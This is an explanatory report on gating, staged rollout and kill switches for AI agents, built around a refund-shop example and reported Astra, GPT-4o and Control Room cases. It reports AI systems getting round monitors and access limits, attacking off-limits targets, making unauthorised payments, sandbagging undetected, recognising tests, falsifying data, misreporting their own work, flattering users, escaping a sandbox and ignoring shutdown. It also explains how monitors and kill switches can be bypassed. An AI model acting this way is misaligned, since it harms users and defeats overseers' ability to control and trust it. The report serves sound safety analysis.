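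OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the August finding, and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation, and monitoring of all its tool use. Before employees could use Astra, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard against which readers could check the decision to release Astra.

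The approval came with conditions. According to The Next Web (2026), the public version refuses to write code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like an attack. Business customers get access only after their administrator turns it on. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests.

The card compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these tests ran without the released product's outer safeguards, and many were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not estimate everyday behaviour.

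| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as bait | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Made unauthorised transactions in simulated office work, under a policy of asking for confirmation | 7.4% | 4.3% |
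| Serious misbehaviour flagged in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better on every line, but the shop could not count the transactions result as a pass, because 4.3% is more than eight times its limit of one wrongful payment in 200. OpenAI's tasks were harder than most refund requests, so the shop's own rate might be much lower, but it would have to run its own test to find out.

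Astra did worse than Sol on one important measure. Its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misbehaviour, was less revealing. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that its alignment tests showed the model was more likely to respect restrictions. But when the reasoning reveals less, it is harder to tell whether a model passed those tests because it is well behaved or because it detected that it was being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised this concern when Astra came out.

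Outside testers also found behaviour that OpenAI's own tests had missed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks, which complicates OpenAI's description of Astra as the better aligned of the two.

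### What a clean test result proves

Three of Astra's results in the table are zeros. How much a zero proves depends on how many tests produced it. Suppose a product fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

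*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a product that handles ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. The shop would need 150,000 test cases without a failure to show that a fault occurs less than once in 50,000 conversations.

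The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 cases represent 99% of what customers ask but omit the other 1%, perhaps complaints in a language that nobody on the team speaks. If the agent fails on half of those complaints, its overall failure rate is about 0.5%, five times the bound, even though it passed every test. Running the same scenario a hundred times has a similar weakness, because the runs are not independent samples of what customers do.

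An upper bound on how often a model misbehaves can be correct for the prompt tested but fail to hold after a modest change of wording. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that false data labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times the bound.

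Attackers pose a further problem because they choose their requests and try again. An average over ordinary requests would therefore be a poor guide to the shop's risk from fraudsters. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with instructions hidden in web pages, files and other material. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one attack would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27% for Sol.

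The bound weakens again if a model recognises a test and behaves better as a result. Suppose it recognises half of the 3,000 tests and never fails on those. Only the other 1,500 are evidence about real use, so the bound doubles to 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, a clean run puts no limit on the failure rate in real use. Apollo found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

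A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports a real improvement, though the filter only catches suspicions that the models wrote down. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI could not tell whether Astra attacked outside targets partly because it had worked out that they were simulated.

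OpenAI acknowledges much of this. Six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of limitations and stated that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. That wording would have been more useful in the report before the decision.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on September 28 that it had shelved the release because the model had not met the company's safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The November post also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet those standards.

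Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model failed on two counts. It was less reliable than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also less truthful about what it had and had not done. An agent with both faults is hard to supervise because people would rely on its own reports to find out that it had exceeded its scope.

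Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect: it was less prone to "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished a task. A gate that scored only completed tasks would therefore have counted GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. Jain said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. The shop would face the same trade-off on a small scale, because an agent that tries harder to resolve every complaint may also try harder to get round the refund limit.

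The public accounts don't give GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores or the threshold it missed, so outsiders cannot tell how badly it failed or whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing the results. The two Astra decisions are consistent with a simple rule that a new model must behave better than the last one. Such a rule prevents models from getting worse, but if the previous model was poor, its successor can pass and still be unsafe. A fixed limit, like the shop's one in 200, avoids this problem.

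### Testing the gate

A gate is a kind of test, and it can make two errors: a wrong pass, which lets a defective version through, and a wrong block, which holds back a sound one. Some of these errors follow from the arithmetic of the criteria. The shop allows up to ten wrongful payments in 2,000 test cases, or one in 200. Suppose it submits a sound version with a true error rate of 0.4% and a defective one with a rate of 0.75%.

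| Wrongful payments allowed in 2,000 cases | Chance that the sound version passes | Chance that the defective version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 82% | 12% |
| Four | 10% | Under 0.1% |

With a limit of ten, the gate passes about one in eight defective versions of this kind. The shop needs a limit of four to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 200, but that limit would block the sound version nine times out of ten. More test cases would let the shop keep the same confidence and block the sound version less often. With 20,000 cases, it could allow 83 wrongful payments, and the sound version would pass about two times in three.

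The shop can't calculate whether its test cases cover the right faults or whether managers will act on a bad result, but it can check both by planting defects. Someone outside the test team prepares several altered versions of the agent. One pays twice when a customer quotes the order number in a particular format. Another ignores the $200 limit if the customer claims a manager has approved the refund. A third behaves well, but its kill switch leaves queued payments running. The same person mixes in sound versions so that a gate that blocks everything doesn't get a perfect score. All the versions run only in the copy of the shop's systems, so a defective version that passes can't reach customers.

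The shop then counts how many releases the gate wrongly passed and how many it wrongly blocked, and looks at where each error arose. More tests won't help if the tests caught the double payment but the report left it out, or if the report was clear and the managers approved the release anyway.

A gate that catches all twenty planted defects could still miss up to about 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. The 3/*n* rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high for a sample this small. Planted defects are also likely to be easier to find than real ones, because somebody had to think of them.

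OpenAI already tests some of its safeguards in a similar way. It checks new models against jailbreaks that testers found earlier, and feeds its monitors artificial examples of the most severe misbehaviour. It also replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its newer monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so replaying an incident the designers had not seen would be a harder test. A replay also measures only how long detection takes, because nobody has to decide how to respond to the alert.

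### Commercial pressure

A company that sets its own release criteria can also loosen them when a launch is at stake, and there is some evidence that OpenAI has done so. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but that its 2025 framework allowed it to release even a model with Critical risk if a rival had released something similar. Safety experts disagreed about the change, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the policy at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from the same period that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, since an automated test can be both quicker and better, but the length of a review isn't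 enough to tell.

In 2026, however, failed criteria did delay work. After the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings about Astra, OpenAI paused one form of training on its upcoming models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports substantial engineering work, significant costs and delays to research. The expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference.

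These delays show that commercial pressure doesn't always win, but they don't show that OpenAI would follow its criteria without a recent public incident. All of them came after a public break-in, when another incident would have been very expensive for OpenAI, so the company had a commercial reason to be cautious. A delay that cost the company money when nobody outside was paying attention would be a better test, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about one unless the company publishes it.

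Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. His objection would hold even if every OpenAI decision so far had been right, because the public has no say in the next one. A company that keeps the decision could still make its release gate easier to check by publishing its criteria before testing begins and releasing scores for the models it holds back as well as those it ships.

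## Limited release to real users

After a version passes its release gate, companies often release it in stages, starting with a few users, so that fewer people encounter any faults the tests missed. Google's *Canarying Releases*, part of the company's guidance on running reliable online services, calls this initial trial a canary, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas.

Google reports that new software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so it makes sense to trial each change as it is released. According to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is Waze's own estimate, and it covers ordinary software rather than AI products.

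### From approval to full release

The first step can be a shadow deployment, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends for high-risk medical uses. The new version runs beside the existing process, and staff record its outputs without acting on them. At the refund shop, employees would keep handling complaints while the agent received a copy of each one and recorded what it would have paid. The agent must have no access to the real payment system during this test. Google warns that even artificial traffic might cause a billing system to charge real customers. A shadow deployment also can't show how customers would respond to the agent, because they are still dealing with employees.

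Internal use comes next, and it works only if employees run the version that customers will get. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that one change reduced how much the model reasoned by default, another had a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and the third told it to keep its answers short. Internal use and testing did not reveal how harmful the changes would be. According to InfoQ (2026), one reason was that employees were using different builds from the public. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public build.

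The company then gives the new version to a small share of customers. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, started each new version of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic. Staff watch customer satisfaction, errors and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person. For changes to an AI product's written instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests a share of 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours, with an immediate rollback if quality or satisfaction falls.

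The shop's full plan might look like this.

| Stage | Who deals with the agent | Shortest wait | Rule for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nobody, as it works on copies | One week | Any proposed payment over $200 |
| Internal use | Employees returning their own orders | One week | Any order refunded twice |
| First customers | 2% of customers | Two weeks | A double refund, or wrongful refunds above one in 50 |
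| Wider release | 10%, then 50% | One week at each share | The same limits, or clearly more complaints than on the old version |
| Full release | Everyone | None | The same limits, with the old version kept ready |

Some of these rules can work automatically. Software can detect a double refund within seconds and return every customer to the old version. Deciding whether a refund was wrongful often requires a person to read the conversation, so that rule takes longer to trigger. For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use.

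Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that every trial needs an explicit stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop it. Besides limiting the share of users, a company can reduce the risk by restricting the agent's tools, number of actions or spending. For an agent that can change records, Lonkar suggests replacing the live trial with a shadow deployment or human approval of each action. These proposals are sensible, but Lonkar has tested only the statistical part of the method, in a simulation without a real agent.

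### Comparing the versions fairly

Google's method compares users on the new version with a control group of users who are still on the old version at the same time. Comparing this week with last week is riskier because demand changes from day to day. If the shop launched its agent on a Monday after a holiday, returns would rise whichever version customers used.

The monitoring system must report errors for the new version separately from those for the old one. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which staff could mistake for ordinary variation.

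Google advises choosing no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reveal problems that users would notice. If the limits on these measures are too strict, good versions will keep failing and staff may start to ignore the results. Early stages should rely on clear signs such as crashes, while later stages, with more users, can include measures that vary more. Google also strongly advises running only one trial at a time. The Claude Code changes show why, because they affected different users on different dates and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

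The shop should assign each customer to one version of the agent for the whole trial, because a customer who met both the old agent and the new one would belong to neither group. The team also has to define what counts as a version. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes the prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies. Changing any of these can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. Some agents also rewrite their own instructions or memory. Lonkar would forbid this during a trial, because the agent under observation would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

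A model's performance can also change when conditions outside the product change. For example, a new courier might cause a type of complaint that neither version has handled before. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on using canary releases under such conditions. Comparing the new version with a control group helps, but both can get worse together, so Google recommends setting fixed limits as well.

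### Why rare faults need long trials

Suppose an AI product has five million sessions a day. A serious fault normally occurs in one session in 10,000, and a new version doubles that rate. The company sends 1% of sessions, or 50,000 a day, to the new version.

Expected faults per day, old rate: 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5

Expected faults per day, new rate: 50,000 × 2/10,000 = 10

The actual count varies by chance. If the faults are independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* faults when the expected number is *λ* is

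P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

The company sets an alarm threshold and rolls back if the count reaches it. The results below come from adding the probabilities of every count at or above the threshold. A false alarm means rolling back a version that is no worse than the old one.

| Length of trial | Expected faults, old rate | Expected faults, doubled rate | Alarm at | Chance of catching the change | Chance of a false alarm |
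|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% | 3% |
| Four days | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% | 3% |

After one day, the alarm catches a version that is twice as dangerous only slightly more than half the time. The longer trial works better because the gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time. Waiting four days causes about 20 extra faults, compared with about 500 a day if the version were released to everyone.

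Using the one-day alarm on each of the four days would catch the change about 96% of the time, often sooner, but would raise the chance of a false alarm to 12%. Lonkar warns against such repeated checking unless the method allows for it. The company could instead keep the four-day alarm at 29 and add a daily emergency alarm at 15. A sound version would almost never trigger the emergency alarm, but a version with ten times the usual fault rate would almost certainly trigger it on the first day.

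These figures also assume that the company recognises every fault. If its monitors recognise only one in four, the company needs 16 days to gather the same evidence. If the normal rate is one in a million sessions instead of one in 10,000, it needs 400 days. At full release, gathering that evidence would take four days, so a company may have no practical way to detect a very rare fault until everyone has the new version. That is a reason to keep monitoring after full release and to keep the old version ready.

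Small companies are even less likely to catch rare faults this way. The shop's two-week trial at 2% covers only 2,800 conversations, so the double-refund fault, which occurs in one in 50,000 conversations, has about a 5% chance of appearing.

Some harms appear only after a trial has ended, even if the trial is lengthened. Customers may not notice a missing refund until their next card statement arrives, and a user may come to depend on a chatbot over months. To detect such harms, the company has to keep following the first group of users after it widens the release.

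### Complaints, experts and transcripts

Counting known faults also fails when nobody has thought of the fault. Other signals can help, although each has weaknesses.

**Complaints** can reveal problems that the company never thought to measure. User reports led Anthropic to the Claude Code faults, but at first the company found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A company that recorded which version each complaint concerns could compare the complaint rates of the two groups. Complaints still miss harms that users enjoy or don't notice, such as a duplicate refund, which a customer has little reason to report.

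**Expert review** can catch changes in an agent's manner that no metric measures yet. For example, an experienced reviewer can notice within an hour that an agent has become pushy. However, the reviewer's judgement is hard to check, and a manager who has good metrics may dismiss it.

**Sampled transcripts** show what the product did. Reviewers who read 500 random sessions from a day of the trial would find about 25 examples of a change that affects one session in 20. They would have a 10% chance of seeing at least one case of the doubled fault, which affects one session in 5,000. To find rare faults, they should also read unusual sessions, such as very long ones or those that led to a complaint. Customers can analyse transcripts too. InfoQ describes how Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing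 code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she reported.

Satisfaction scores need careful interpretation. Gupta and colleagues found that versions of Nubank's agent with fewer failures in offline tests, which don't involve live users, also satisfied customers more. That suggests good tests can predict ordinary quality. But they also point out that an agent can raise its score by passing difficult customers to people. A high score can also hide harm if users like the harmful behaviour.

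### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into that problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

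The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests generally looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions, and that users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

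The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then measured users' approval to see whether the update was an improvement. A version that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial. More users or a longer trial would only have measured approval more precisely.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The newspaper's account suggests a clearer warning. Before the release, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. By either account, OpenAI knew that experienced people had doubts.

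OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and the testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Its release process included expert opinion, but no rule allowed that opinion to block a launch.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday and completed it on Friday, which left almost no time to learn from one group of users before releasing the model to the next. Users complained immediately. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. It started a full rollback on Monday.

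The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version first and paying users followed on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days, most of them before the rollback began. Holding the release at 10% for a week would probably have limited the harm, given how quickly users complained, but only if OpenAI had acted on the complaints.

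Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company should therefore test its fallback version for the fault that prompted the rollback.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and, in some cases, run an early trial for volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

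OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy, which the April trial had missed. In the GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy in early live trials was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In October 2025, it published results from further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Outside research also points to an improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites university researchers who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. According to OpenAI, newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.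 ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so the remaining failures could still affect many people.

It is harder to tell whether a model's behaviour can now block its launch when users like it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise, but that model's faults included exceeding its authorised scope, which is more obviously dangerous than flattery. Commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Outsiders see little of the live trials, because the results in system cards come from offline tests unless otherwise noted, as OpenAI (2026) states in the card for GPT-5.5.

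### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback doesn't undo what the product has already done. Suppose the new refund agent writes "manager approved" in a customer's file by mistake. After the rollback, the old agent may read the note and pay the refund. The shop would have to find and correct every note the new version wrote, or restore a saved copy of the files and lose the correct entries made since. Lonkar recommends rehearsing this recovery and checking that the old version can still read the stored data.

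Messages and payments that have left the company are harder to recover. The shop can send a correction or ask for its money back, but some customers will already have acted on what the agent told them. A rollback can also cause new errors if the old version repeats a task that the new one left unfinished. Nubank designs its agents' tools so that repeating a request has no further effect. With the same design, the shop's old agent could retry an interrupted refund without paying twice.

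Other people may also have come to rely on the new version. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, notes that businesses increasingly build their work around AI tools, so a change in a tool's behaviour affects their own systems. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it had to add an instruction to look up customer data before replying, which the older model had done without being told. A business that has adapted to a new model may need to test its product again if the supplier returns to the old one.

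Individual users can also resist losing a version. OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It retired the model on February 13, 2026, nearly ten months after the April update. A version becomes harder to withdraw the longer people use it, so developers have reason to look for harmful attachment while few people have access.

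A company can prepare for these limits before the trial starts by identifying the actions it can't reverse. The shop, for instance, could hold each refund from the new agent for an hour before sending the money. If an alarm went off during that hour, it could still cancel the payment.

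## How a kill switch is built

Holding each refund for an hour helps only if somebody can cancel it during that hour. That depends on where the kill switch acts, because an agent is made of several programs, often running on computers owned by different companies.

The refund agent works in a loop. The shop's program sends a complaint to the model, which returns text. If the text contains a request to use a tool, such as one that refunds an order, the program passes the request to the payment system, which checks the credential and sends the money. The program then gives the model the result, and the loop repeats. A kill switch can break the loop before the model produces output, before the program uses the tool, or when the payment system checks the credential. The switch must sit outside the model, because experiments such as those in Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT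 ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* show that telling a model to accept shutdown does not reliably stop it.

### Where a stop can act

| Place | What stops | What carries on | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One answer or one use of a tool | The rest of the conversation, in which the agent may try again | The shop's program, or a filter at the supplier |
| Session | One conversation and its remaining steps | Other conversations, and tasks this one passed to other programs | The shop |
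| Agent | All of the agent's conversations | Other agents, and payments already in the queue | The shop |
| Customer account | Everything one customer does with the agent | Other customers, and the same person under a new account | The shop for its customers, the supplier for the shop |
| Tool or credential | Every action that needs it | Conversations, other tools, and payments the bank has accepted | The shop, or whoever issued the credential |
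| Product feature | One function, for all users | Other functions, and work the feature has already started | The product's maker |
| Model version | Every product that uses it on the supplier's servers | Other versions, and copies on other people's computers | The supplier |
| Inference service | All new output from its models | Ordinary programs, including any that send queued payments | The supplier |
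| Computers | Every program on them | Programs elsewhere, and anything already sent | The data centre's owner or the cloud company |

Nobody controls all nine places. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the developer who trains a model is often not the company that runs it, and that the user is usually a third party. The shop can stop its own agent in a minute, but it also needs phone numbers for the bank and the model's supplier that someone will answer even on a Saturday night.

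An agent may rephrase a refused request and try again, so the shop's program should end a session after a few refusals. Ending the session can leave work running if the agent has passed part of its task to another program. Every task therefore needs to carry the number of the session that started it, so that this work can be stopped too.

The best way for the shop to stop an agent that spends money is usually to revoke its credential, because the payment system then enforces the stop even if the shop's own program is faulty. The agent needs its own credential, because revoking one it shares with the staff would also stop the people who are supposed to take over. Some services issue temporary passes that stay valid for a while after the shop revokes the credential behind them, so the shop should find out how long its payment provider takes to refuse the agent after revocation.

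Software companies often turn product features off with a flag, a setting the program reads while running. Staff can change the flag in seconds without releasing new code. Unleash, which sells flag-management software, cites two outages from 2025 that were unrelated to AI. Google Cloud failed worldwide after a routine change went out without a flag, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was down for five hours after a configuration update. Cloudflare then promised more global kill switches. Unleash has a commercial interest in promoting flags, but it also cites Google's own review, which found that a flag would have exposed the fault before the change went live.

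Customers can also control a feature switch. Newsroom Test's *OpenAI adds a security kill switch, signals ChatGPT is becoming something bigger* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, which lets a business turn off live web browsing and ChatGPT's other outbound channels. This leaves fewer ways for instructions hidden in a document to leak its contents to an attacker, but it also removes much of what makes the tool useful to the business.

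Withdrawing a model version affects every product built on it. If the shop's program responds by automatically switching to another version, customers will deal with an agent that never passed the shop's release gate. The program should switch to the fallback instead.

The broadest way to stop an AI system is to turn off the computers it runs on. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run on many machines at once, so there is no single plug to pull. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off a system's computing power. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need strengthening against determined attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that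 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also wants kill switches built into AI hardware. For the refund shop, this kind of switch would be far too broad, because the same machines serve thousands of other businesses.

### Scheduled tasks, customers' copies and published weights

An agent can leave behind scheduled tasks that restart it after it has been stopped. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer at 8 p.m. that it will check again overnight, and the shop's program schedules a task for 2 a.m. If the manager stops the agent at 9 p.m. by ending its conversations, the task will still start a new one. The shop needs a list of everything that can start the agent, and each scheduled task should check whether a stop is in force before starting it.

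Copies on customers' computers are harder to stop. Suppose the shop sells its agent to other retailers, who run it on their own servers. The shop can revoke credentials it issued and ask the retailers to switch the agent off, but each retailer controls its own copy. A contract can require them to act within an hour. The shop can also build the agent to require new permission from it every day. A retailer with enough technical skill could remove that check, and retailers who left it in place would lose the agent whenever the shop's permission service broke down.

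A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. It can take down the download page and stop running the model on its own servers, but anyone who has a copy can keep using it and pass it on. Ansari expects commercial providers' controls to become less effective for models that people run themselves. Further training can also remove safeguards inside the model, but controls on a platform that hosts it can survive. A shop that runs published weights can therefore still revoke its own agent's credentials. Because the developer cannot correct a bad release later, the release gate has to be stricter for published weights.

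Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI models during inference, and finds that fifteen already use technology in commercial production. That rating covers only whether the technology exists. It is ready for cases where the company cooperates and users have low or medium skill, but Ansari rates none of the twenty methods adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

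### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on November 9, 2026, acts at the inference service. It covers only internal research, so it would not stop ChatGPT or a model that a business rents from OpenAI.

A research job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, gets its output from an inference engine, which is a model running on a group of processors. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job can use several engines and one engine can serve several jobs. Switching off an engine might therefore interrupt innocent jobs while the dangerous one continued on another engine. Control Room avoids this by giving each job its own identifier. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

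1. A researcher starts a job. The job's program registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The program attaches the identifier to each request for model output.
4. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
5. If it does, the model generates the output and the engine returns it to the program.
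6. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an order, and Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
7. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request. Every other engine refuses that job too.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because a cache stores recent permissions so that the engines don't have to contact the central service for every request. If a job makes 1,000 requests a second and each permission lasts 30 seconds, an engine could check once instead of 30,000 times, but a stopped job might keep getting output until the stored permission expired. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. At the refund agent's Saturday rate of five a minute, a 35-second delay would allow about three more wrongful payments.

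OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write and change the job programs themselves. Raj reports that the company considers those programs too decentralised to hold critical protections, whereas all research inference passes through a few uniform sections of code. A badly written experiment therefore can't bypass the stop by ignoring it. However, the experiment's program keeps running and could still execute a script that the model wrote before the stop.

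On the day of the announcement, the fail-closed design, in which engines refuse all requests while Control Room is down, already covered research on frontier models. OpenAI expected to extend it to all other research jobs within days. Somebody could still avoid the check by starting an engine that isn't connected to Control Room, so OpenAI continuously searches for such engines with ordinary programs and AI agents.

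The published design is sound in principle, but the only evidence that it works comes from OpenAI. CIOL found no independent security assessment showing that OpenAI has closed every way around the check. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### Stopping a deployed product

The refund shop needs a kill switch for a product that acts in other companies' systems. Several technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, have developed kill switches in response to the year's incidents, according to *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* in The Indian Express. MuleSoft also has one, Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs.

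MuleSoft claims that "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Axios reports this claim without supporting test results. It would be hard to prove, because the product would need a record of every credential the agent could use, including any password an employee once pasted into a conversation. A prospective customer should ask to see the product stop an agent that has a second credential the operator forgot to register.

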